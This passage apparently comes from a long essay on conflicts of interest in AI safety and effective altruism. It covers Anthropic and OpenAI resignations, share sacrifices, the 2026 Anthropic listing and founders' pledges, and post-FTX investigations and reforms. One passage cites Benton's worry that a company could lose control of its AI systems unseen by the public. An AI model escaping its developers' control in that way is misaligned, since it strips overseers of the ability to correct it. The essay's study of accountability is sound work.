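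Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, the opposite of the choice Karnofsky later made. Some advocates thought he should have stayed on the board, because Open Philanthropy could have found another grantmaker with similar views more easily than it could get another board seat.

Two of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also left. Anthropic's notice, which *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces, gives a reason for each departure. Jason Matheny, who led RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to pre-empt potential conflicts with its policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests companies' models.

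Christiano left at the right time, as he took the government job, but Matheny left late. Anthropic had named Matheny as a trustee by September 2023, and RAND, which he headed, was helping to draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed at the end of October. He was therefore helping to oversee an AI company while his organisation advised the government on rules for such companies. If that conflict was serious enough to leave over in December, it was at least as serious in October. He had no money at stake, because Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* requires trustees to be financially disinterested, and nobody has shown that his position affected RAND's advice.

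The two resignations left three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, who led global health charities, and Zachary Robinson. Each resignation was reasonable on its own, but together they removed the trustees who knew most about AI.

When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, Anthropic said only that they had "concluded their terms". Terms last one year, and the trustees elect their own successors. The same announcement could cover a trustee who resigned quietly, one whose colleagues declined to re-elect her, or one who had simply served long enough. Robinson praised the company's leaders when he left, so there is no sign that he left in protest. Publishing a reason, as Anthropic did for Matheny and Christiano, would let outsiders tell these kinds of departure apart.

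### Selling, forfeiting and risking shares

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in Anthropic when the British government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce in June 2023. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them. Recusal would not have worked, since the taskforce existed to examine those companies. The sale probably cost him a lot of money. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in early 2025 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so anyone who sold in 2023 missed at least a 25-fold rise in its value. Few officials will volunteer to give up gains that large, and a government that insists on such sales may end up with advisers who know less about the industry.

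Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned to keep the right to criticise OpenAI. When he left in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares he had already earned, which he valued at about $1.7 million. After journalists revealed the practice the next month, OpenAI said it would not take back departing employees' vested shares, and he kept his. Anthropic had put similar clauses into some severance agreements and dropped them after the criticism of OpenAI.

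Such agreements also weaken disclosure and honesty, since the public can't tell whether a former employee is silent because she has no complaints or because she signed. Kokotajlo's refusal was one of the more useful sacrifices on record because it helped free people who had signed.

Jacob Coxon gave up less than some accounts suggest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after joining and two months before his shares would have vested. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. Those shares could have given him a motive to embarrass Anthropic, though his statement accused both companies, which makes that motive less plausible.

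A financial sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere. It says much less about whether they are right.

### Leaving in protest

Anthropic grew out of a protest over AI safety at OpenAI. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a newspaper report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked OpenAI's board to push Sam Altman out, failed, and then left to start Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the founders thought OpenAI's leaders were careless about safety and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some add that Altman and Dario Amodei clashed personally.

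Five years later, people were leaving Anthropic with much the same complaint. Coxon said in his resignation statement, quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had set out to make companies compete on safety and remained true to that aim.

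Coxon's own evidence was limited. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. His resignation was a well-placed person's forecast rather than an exposé of misconduct. He had support from a more senior insider, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

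Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that governments won't agree to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are building, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. His move shows that a member of a company's safety team can also protest by going to work for an organisation that evaluates the company.

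By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's complaint is easier to test than Coxon's because OpenAI publishes the reports. If the next few are shorter, vaguer or later than those he supervised, that will support his complaint.

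### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking researchers he had trained or influenced to leave AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He said he used to play down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to carry on with work he loved. He thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have.

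Bengio was also openly recruiting. In the letter, he describes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and says that it and similar groups lack people like his readers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. The recruiting strengthens his argument in one way, because he was offering readers somewhere else to work.

The usual argument against resigning is that someone less careful will take the job. Benton writes that many safety researchers want to do right, but believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, but people with high salaries and unvested shares also have a financial reason to believe it.

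Suppose a safety researcher does 10 units of good a year by finding faults in models and 4 units of harm by making them easier to sell, for a net 6 units of good. If she left, she could do 5 units of good a year at an independent evaluator.

| Who takes her old job | What that person adds | What her staying adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone nearly as careful | 7 − 4 = +3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Leave |
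| Someone careless | 1 − 4 = −3 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Stay |
| Nobody | 0 | 6 | Stay |

She should leave if her successor would find more than half as many faults as she does. Her contribution to sales makes no difference as long as somebody fills the job, because her successor would contribute the same amount. Bengio's point about shipping matters only if the company can't replace the people who leave. If nobody took her job and she was doing 6 units of harm instead of 4, leaving would be better. His appeal is therefore more persuasive as a call for many people to leave at once than as advice to one person.

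The calculation also gives different results for jobs that people tend to lump together. According to Goertzel, Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A less conscientious successor would probably build much the same model, so the reply hardly applies to him. It applies more strongly to Hubinger, whose successor might not press the company on its lack of a plan.

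The best evidence on whether departures dilute expertise would be a record of what happened to jobs after people left them. In one small example that fits the claim, later trustees of Anthropic's trust have included a national security specialist, a judge and an astrophysicist, none known mainly for work on AI safety. These successors may still be just as careful as Matheny and Christiano were.

It would also help to know whether insiders have changed any important decision. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Minutes or testimony showing that its safety staff brought this about despite commercial pressure would be a strong argument for staying, but the decision would not support staying if executives dropped the model because it didn't work well. Companies rarely publish such records, and the people best placed to describe how these decisions were made are employees,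 who have an interest in believing that their own work matters.

Protests are easier to observe from outside. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and the company heads' calls to slow down followed within days. He could hardly have achieved that by staying another four months. But those calls will succeed only if someone slows down, and the tenth such resignation will get less attention than the first.

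Until better evidence exists, people who stay can at least guard against deceiving themselves by writing down what would make them leave, such as a release over the safety team's objection, and giving the list to someone outside the company. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning suggests that a private resolution wouldn't be enough.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as letting the founders run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. On that reading, a founder who resigned in protest would bring the company closer to independent control, whoever took the job next.

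### People who kept their roles

Some directors have stayed on a board when others wanted them to leave. Toner stayed on OpenAI's board until the settlement that reinstated Altman, although Fortune reported that she said he had lied to other directors to get her removed. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat even though most of the staff wanted the whole board to resign.

Both had good reason to refuse. Toner's job was to supervise Altman, who wanted her gone, and because D'Angelo stayed, the new board had one member who had heard the evidence against Altman. A request to step down deserves more weight when it cites a specific conflict and comes from someone the director doesn't supervise.

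Other advocates have moved towards the companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left on 31 October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He published his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) and said that he had first shown the piece to communications staff at both organisations. He gave up one job before starting the other, so the move would not normally count as a breach of conflict-of-interest rules. But when staff of the largest AI safety funder regularly move to one of the companies its grantees scrutinise, those who remain may hesitate to offend a future employer. A waiting period between the two jobs, which many governments impose on departing officials, would reduce this problem.

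### The Anthropic fortune

The question of who should give up money involved much larger sums after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings. In October those holdings were worth about $99 billion, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). By the time the shares went on sale, the pledge was worth $112 billion, the figure used in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Giving away 1% of that a year would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

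Anthropic's founders are not legally required to give what they have pledged. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The company has gone further by putting 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth roughly $74 billion a few days after the listing. It also offers to match employees' donations with up to three dollars for every dollar they give.

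A pledge to give away shares later is a much weaker safeguard than selling them now. Until the founders sell, their personal wealth and the size of their future gifts both depend on the company's success. If Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, the $112 billion would shrink to about $75 billion. A founder who wanted to delay a dangerous model might have to weigh the delay against tens of billions of dollars for charity, which could be harder to resist than a purely selfish temptation. Charities that expect the money also benefit from a higher share price. Dustin Moskovitz's decision to move his Anthropic stake into his charity removed his chance of personal profit, but the charity still stood to gain if the shares rose.

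*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this dependence would erode safety groups' ability to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if everyone involved behaved well. Groups whose evaluations or research fit with Anthropic's continued operation are well placed to get its employees' money. Groups that want the company to stop or submit to outside authority, such as PauseAI, probably aren't. The argument is plausible because nobody would have to give instructions for this to happen. It is still a prediction, since most of the money hasn't been donated yet, but it will be easy to check in a few years by counting how much went to Anthropic's harshest critics.

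Williams published his case against effective altruists' closeness to AI companies on the day of the listing. He also accused the movement of being too open to handing the future to AI, and wanted humanists to lead instead. The next day, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected to how many of Anthropic's new billionaires and multimillionaires are effective altruists, openly or not. These complaints need different answers, because selling shares would remove a conflict of interest but would not satisfy someone who objects to the owners' beliefs.

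Nobody knows how much of Anthropic effective altruists own. The founders' holdings are public, but Dario and Daniela Amodei reject the label, and many of the company's more than 5,000 employees have no connection to the movement. The argument about conflicts of interest works better when applied to AI safety groups in general, because a group that evaluates Anthropic has a conflict if Anthropic's shareholders fund it, whatever those shareholders believe.

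The founders have so far only stated their pledges. They could reduce the conflict of interest by making the pledges irrevocable, selling their shares on a fixed schedule and letting people with no stake in the company choose the recipients. An evaluator could refuse money from anyone who owns shares in a company it tests, or at least publish what fraction of its income comes from such shareholders.

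## How breaches are investigated and punished

Suppose a researcher at a group that tests AI models discovers that her director owns Anthropic shares and has hidden them from the foundation that pays the group to test Anthropic's systems. She can take her complaint to at least five places.

| Where she complains | What they can do | Where it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Her group's board | Question the director and dismiss him | Board members may be his friends |
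| The funder | Withhold the next grant | Her own job may depend on that grant |
| The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team | Warn other groups and help keep him out of conferences | The team can't make him answer questions |
| An online forum | Let everyone read the accusation | Nobody has to find out whether she is right |
| A regulator, the police or a court | Demand documents and impose legal penalties | Hiding the shares may not be illegal |

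The community health team mainly serves effective altruists, so it can do little to punish an AI safety advocate who has few ties to the movement.

### The community health team

A team at the Centre for Effective Altruism is the nearest thing effective altruism has to a complaints office. Its *Contact our team* page invites reports of harassment, dishonesty and other harmful behaviour, which can be anonymous. The team wants to hear even about matters that may not need action, because several small reports can reveal a pattern.

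The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* says its community health team can talk to someone who has caused harm, restrict them from attending the centre's events and inform other organisations. *What does "community health" mean?* adds that the team gives input on admissions to conferences such as EA Global but isn't responsible for them. A ban is weakest against the people with the most power. It would hurt a student looking for a first job in AI safety much more than a foundation president, who can meet people without going to a conference.

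Confidentiality also limits what the team can do. Under the policy in *Contact people for the EA community*, staff respect a person's wish not to share a report, except in cases such as some crimes and misconduct by staff of the centre's parent organisation. This protects people who fear retaliation. But if the researcher won't let anyone approach her director, the director can't give his side, and the team can't fairly do much to him. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community* acknowledges this difficulty and says the team sometimes gets parts of a case wrong. Such cases take up only a minority of the team's time, and it renamed itself *Community Health and Special Projects* to reflect its other work, such as advising on risky decisions.

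The team has helped some people a great deal. One person whose partner reported an incident to Julia Wise, a contact person on the team, wrote that they could easily have left the movement but felt protected and stayed.

The team is separate from the centre's personnel department, and the centre has handled at least one internal complaint badly. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a woman who worked there describes how a colleague circulated a document containing a sexualised account of her rape, which had happened outside work. Robinson, the centre's chief executive, said the colleague had given the document to personnel staff in autumn 2024 as part of a complaint about someone's behaviour. The staff focused on his complaint and failed to act on what he had written about her. The centre began investigating the document only after she went to its legal team in August 2025. An outside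 investigator found that managers hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent harassment, but saw no evidence that they had knowingly allowed it. Robinson apologised and said the woman should never have had to push for action herself.

### Forums, funders and boards

Forum moderators can remove posts and suspend users, which keeps a discussion orderly but doesn't establish whether an accusation is true. They also have little staff support. *Moving on from the EA Forum* estimates that the centre's online team is devoting the equivalent of just over one and a half full-time staff to the whole site in 2026.

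A funder can impose a much heavier penalty. If Coefficient Giving declined to renew a grant, a small evaluator might have to close, and the funder wouldn't need to prove anything or explain itself in public. But withholding a grant is a clumsy way to punish one person, because the researcher who complained could lose her job along with the director. It also does little to deter anyone else, because outsiders can't tell whether the funder refused the grant because of misconduct or because the project looked weak.

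A board can dismiss a director without closing the group. It can also act against its own members, especially under a regulator's scrutiny. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) describes a case at the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2023 the trustees told the Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, about an old safeguarding incident involving a fellow trustee. They investigated, and the trustee resigned.

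Complaints reach a board only if staff can bypass their managers. Before FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures had a whistleblowing policy, but it lacked clear procedures and some employees may not have known about it. After the collapse, the charity named several contacts, some less involved in effective altruism than others, and added anonymous forms that went straight to its boards. British staff could also get independent advice. The charity didn't promise complete confidentiality, because investigators sometimes need to reveal who complained.

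### The Nonlinear posts

In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked with Oliver Habryka on LessWrong, published a long post about Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects. Two former workers, whom he called "Alice" and "Chloe", had told him that Nonlinear's leaders paid them very little and mistreated them. Both said they feared retaliation. Pace paid each of them $5,000 for coming forward. Nonlinear disputed the claims, asked for another week to gather evidence and threatened to sue for libel, but Pace published without waiting. In December, Nonlinear posted a long rebuttal with its own documents, and other writers criticised Pace for not looking at that evidence first.

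Pace's post reached people whom a confidential complaint would not have, including anyone considering a job at Nonlinear. But it damaged the organisation's reputation three months before readers saw its full defence. Pace had a reason to hurry, since delay would have given Nonlinear more time to pressure his sources, but a week was a short time to wait before making such serious accusations. No court has ruled on them, so readers have had to judge between two very long documents themselves.

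### Early warnings about Bankman-Fried

Many of Alameda's staff broke with Sam Bankman-Fried in 2018. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people had repeatedly warned leading effective altruists about him years before FTX collapsed, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism had conducted an internal investigation in 2019. Bankman-Fried had once sat on the board of the centre's American charity. The leaders who heard the warnings didn't pass them on to the wider movement, which continued to treat him as a success.

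People still disagree about how much the warnings were worth. In the comments on Rebecca Kagan's 2024 statement about leaving the board of Effective Ventures, one person argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that nobody would trust a bank whose main safeguard was its executives hearing gossip. Another replied that "rumour" was a misleading word for accounts from former colleagues who had seen specific acts of serious dishonesty.

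A rough calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that 10% of very large donors are seriously dishonest, and that each former colleague has a 60% chance of warning others about a dishonest donor and a 20% chance of warning them about an honest one. One warning raises the chance that a donor is dishonest from 10% to 25%, which isn't enough to condemn anyone. Three independent warnings raise it to 75%. But if three organisations receive one warning each and don't share them, each sees only a 25% chance and may do nothing. The people who left Alameda had worked together, so their warnings weren't fully independent, and three of them would raise the chance to less than 75%. Still, a 25% chance would be reason enough to ask for an audit before holding a donor up as an example.

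### What the Mintz investigation established

Soon after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with the company. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents before the investigation ended in September 2023. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

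The only conclusion Effective Ventures published was that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed this and added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified at the trial that only they and he knew. The conclusion is well supported but very narrow, because a trustee who did not know that FTX was taking customers' deposits could still have dismissed a warning that its founder was dishonest.

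Robinson, who was then running the American charity, gave two reasons for publishing nothing more. People had spoken to the investigators in confidence, and publication could have waived legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and their clients. These are ordinary reasons for a charity facing possible lawsuits, but outsiders couldn't check the investigation's conclusion, as was also true of WilmerHale's review of OpenAI.

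### The Charity Commission's findings

The British trustees reported FTX's collapse to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after the company filed for bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later. It used its legal powers several times to obtain information from the trustees and third parties, and published its report on 22 May 2024.

The Charity Commission found that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity. They had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 it held from FTX and sought clearance from the National Crime Agency in case the money was criminal property.

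The Commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before FTX collapsed. It wasn't always clear whether Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill were acting for the charity or for FTX's charitable arm. The charity didn't require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the collapse. It gave trustees and staff no formal training on conflicts, and it didn't follow or regularly review its own financial policies as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence that these weaknesses had led to an unmanaged conflict over FTX's money.

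Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". This fairly describes the trustees' conduct, since the Charity Commission's (2024) press release also reported no evidence of improper conduct, but it leaves out the weaknesses. The Commission's only regulatory action was to give formal advice in January 2024. Its inquiry covered the charity's assets and governance, so it didn't settle whether leading effective altruists had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried.

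### Repaying the money and breaking up the charity

By December 2023 the British and American charities had together paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money came from FTX or from donors who had agreed to its use. The payment was a settlement, not a fine, and the Commission took no part in negotiating it.

The British charity paid about $4.2 million of the total, so the American one must have paid about $22.5 million. The fullest public inquiry therefore covered the charity that had received only 16% of the money.

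Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that it would turn its projects into independent organisations. It had grown to about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and, until they left, Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most of the remaining projects wanted to leave. While they shared a legal entity, a lawsuit over one project's conduct threatened all the others. Some projects had also spent money that FTX had promised but not yet paid, and so used up funds that weren't meant for them.

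Breaking up Effective Ventures limits how far one project's mistakes can spread and gives each project a board with time to supervise it. But it also removes a body that could impose the same rules on all of them. The charity checked the background of anyone who gave more than $50,000 and kept a list of people whose money it wouldn't accept. Each departing project can copy these rules, weaken them or drop them.

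### Kagan's resignation

When Kagan left the American charity's board in 2023, the charity invited her in its notice, *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, to say more publicly about her disagreements with it. The notice also announced that Robinson, already the charity's interim chief executive, had joined the board that supervised him.

In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan (2024) wrote that she had delayed speaking out because it had serious downsides for her and she didn't expect it to change anything. She accused some of the movement's leaders of ignoring warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoting him as a good person and then showing no interest in reform once the fraud came out. In her view, Mintz had mainly examined the charity's legal risk. She wanted an outside investigation of the whole movement's relationship with FTX, with published results, and a clear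 statement of who, if anyone, leads effective altruism.

Kagan didn't name the leaders or describe the warning signs, so readers can't check her account. But she was on the board during the crisis, which makes her a better witness than most critics. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* repeated her demand in July 2024. Another post from that year, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to*, explained that the trial was no substitute because courts and regulators can find out who committed or knew about a crime, but effective altruists have to work out their own indirect responsibility for it.

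In October 2024, Robinson argued against a further inquiry. He thought that journalists and courts had already uncovered a great deal, and that anyone who knew more had legal or reputational reasons not to cooperate. An investigator would probably have to promise anonymity and then publish findings too vague to rebuild trust. He also expected sceptics to distrust an investigator from inside the movement, and effective altruists to be unconvinced by an outsider.

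These difficulties are real, but some have eased. The trial is over, the charity has settled with the estate, and its staff no longer need approval for most of what they say about FTX. Habryka suggested choosing someone widely regarded as independent, such as Tyler Cowen, and having the centre and Effective Ventures let their staff speak freely. An inquiry as expensive as the first would cost less than 3% of what the charities repaid. No inquiry of the kind Kagan wanted is publicly known to have taken place by December 2026.

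### The 2023 reform project

In *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023), Julia Wise describes how she, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy tried to work out what should change in effective altruism. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including board members, current and former leaders of organisations, and experts on whistleblowing. She also read nearly every post about reform from the previous year on the movement's forum.

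The project took about two months of one person's work. Its original name, "EA reform taskforce", made it sound more official than it was, and Wise called the name a mistake. The three found few clearly good reforms, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a proposal would help or do harm.

| Proposal | What is publicly known by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better boards | The project advised two large organisations that were already reviewing theirs; Effective Ventures replaced all its trustees |
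| Safer whistleblowing | The project published guidance; Effective Ventures improved its own channels |
| Stronger conflict-of-interest rules | The project published advice for grantmakers; Effective Ventures introduced disclosure forms and annual reminders |
| More people to investigate suspicious conduct | No new body |
| Risk management across the movement | No new body |
| Shared advice on staff policies | Effective Ventures offered its policies to its departing projects |
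| A full inquiry into FTX | None |

Organisations carried out most of the reforms they could make alone. Effective Ventures had its own reasons to make them because a regulator was examining it, so the project deserves little credit for them. Most of the proposals that needed a new institution or cooperation across the movement made no progress.

In the comments, one reader asked whether influential effective altruists had noticed the FTX leaders' luxury penthouse and, if so, what they had done about it. Gooen replied that he had found it weird but only a minor warning sign, given how strange start-ups can be. He still favoured an inquiry but didn't think it was urgent, because he thought a similar disaster was unlikely soon. The reader thought this was how important work gets put off until it is too late.

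### Whether the reforms were real

On 28 March 2024, the day of Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the Washington Post published an article by Robinson, who by then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote that the movement had responded to FTX with reflection and institutional reform, and cited as evidence the Mintz investigation, better checks on donors, updated conflict-of-interest policies and new leaders on the board and staff.

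Habryka called the article a puff piece in the comments on *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* (Emma_2, 2024), a notice from the centre's communications team. He thought the investigation had mainly served to clear the centre's name and had hindered reflection. MacAskill had told Habryka that the board stopped him from publishing his thoughts on FTX during the investigation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former trustee of the British charity, defended the investigation. He argued that hiring outside investigators is riskier for an organisation with something to hide, so the decision to hire them was evidence against a cover-up. A commenter called Jason replied that a guilty organisation would have little to fear from a report it could keep secret, and he guessed that no more than 15 people at the charity had seen this one.

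Jason suggested that the charity announce the questions in advance. They could have included whether anyone had silenced a person with concerns about Bankman-Fried or been negligent in accepting him as a donor. If the charity then refused to publish an answer, readers could draw their own conclusions. Cotton-Barratt said he hadn't thought of this. It is probably the most useful idea in the exchange, because it would let an organisation protect its witnesses without choosing afterwards which questions to answer.

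Later in Emma's thread, Habryka went through Robinson's other evidence. He said the donor checks didn't address the important question, which was why effective altruism had helped to produce FTX, not whether charities should have taken its money. He thought the conflict-of-interest policies might be a real change, but he hadn't seen them. He knew of nobody in the leadership who had lost a job over FTX. He found the board changes the most defensible example, though he attributed most of them to burnout and stress.

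Robinson published a much fuller account that October. Effective Ventures now gave more weight to integrity and operational experience when choosing trustees, and trustees had to declare conflicts whenever they voted. At least one project had decided not to approach a donor because of the new checks. The Charity Commission also confirmed that the charity had strengthened its policies, so Habryka exaggerated when he said reform had been almost completely absent.

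Robinson admitted that Effective Ventures' new donor checks probably wouldn't have uncovered the fraud at FTX, because the screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. Cotton-Barratt likewise said that the reforms did more to show outsiders that the charity was well run than to prevent a similar disaster. The reforms made Effective Ventures a better-run charity, but they would have done little to stop the movement from embracing another dishonest billionaire. People were still arguing about this in May 2026. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) complained that the Centre for Effective Altruism was treating FTX as a problem of branding rather than trust.

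### Why self-policing is weak

Most of the people who could investigate the movement depend on the organisations they would have to examine. Gooen said that no organisation had taken responsibility for an inquiry into FTX. He thought Open Philanthropy was an awkward choice because it had been something of a competitor to FTX as a funder, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was awkward because it had received a lot of FTX's money. He added that funders are often the most powerful people involved and don't like being investigated. His own project had the same problem, since Wise worked for the centre and Donald for Open Philanthropy. An investigator who hopes to keep working in the field has a reason to be gentle with its main funders, even if everyone acts in good faith.

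In November 2022 Effective Ventures required its staff and trustees to get approval for any public statement about FTX, because its lawyers warned that the bankruptcy estate could use such statements against the charity. It relaxed the rule in February 2023, but some staff were confused or frightened and stayed silent. Robinson believes the policy seriously harmed the movement's ability to understand what had happened, but he is still unsure whether it was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits.

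The lawyers were doing their job by protecting their client. If a trustee speaks openly, the charity bears the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it who want to avoid the next fraud. A charity that follows its lawyers' advice will therefore usually say less than the movement needs to know. Robinson recommends that organisations learn how legal privilege works before a crisis, so they can tell which of their lawyers' warnings are too broad.

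Nobody has authority over the whole movement, either. In 2026 Manifund, a charity that helps donors fund AI safety and other work, hired Caroline Ellison, who had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. Robinson objected that she hadn't yet earned enough trust for a role with influence over money, and that Manifund had acted alone on a decision that affected everyone. But he acknowledged that "nobody runs EA" and that Manifund could hire whom it liked. The centre could only refuse to give Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at conferences. This was a mild penalty, though one of Manifund's leaders said he was open to another arrangement if it let Ellison work there with the community's approval.

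### Penalties from inside and outside

| Who acted | Against whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Bankman-Fried | 25 years in prison |
| Federal court | Ellison | Two years in prison |
| FTX's bankruptcy estate | Effective Ventures | Repayment of $26.8 million |
| Charity Commission | Effective Ventures' British charity | Formal advice |
| Effective Ventures' board | A trustee, over a safeguarding incident | Investigation, then resignation |
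| Centre for Effective Altruism | Manifund, for hiring Ellison | No booths at its events |

Only the courts and the bankruptcy estate took away anyone's liberty or large sums of money. The Charity Commission was much milder, but it could demand documents, and it published findings that embarrassed the charity. No organisation within the movement is known to have punished anyone for ignoring warnings about Bankman-Fried. Some of the people involved may not have deserved punishment, but without a public inquiry nobody can say which ones.

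Outside authorities can act only when someone may have broken the law, so penalties for conduct such as playing down a friendship have to come from employers, boards, funders or public criticism.

A funder can make some rules enforceable in court by writing them into a contract. If the foundation's grant agreement required the director to disclose his Anthropic shares, hiding them would be a breach, and the foundation could demand its money back. The researcher could then cite the agreement instead of having to persuade the director's friends that he had done something wrong. The foundation would still have to be willing to enforce the agreement, and its founders may have money in Anthropic too.
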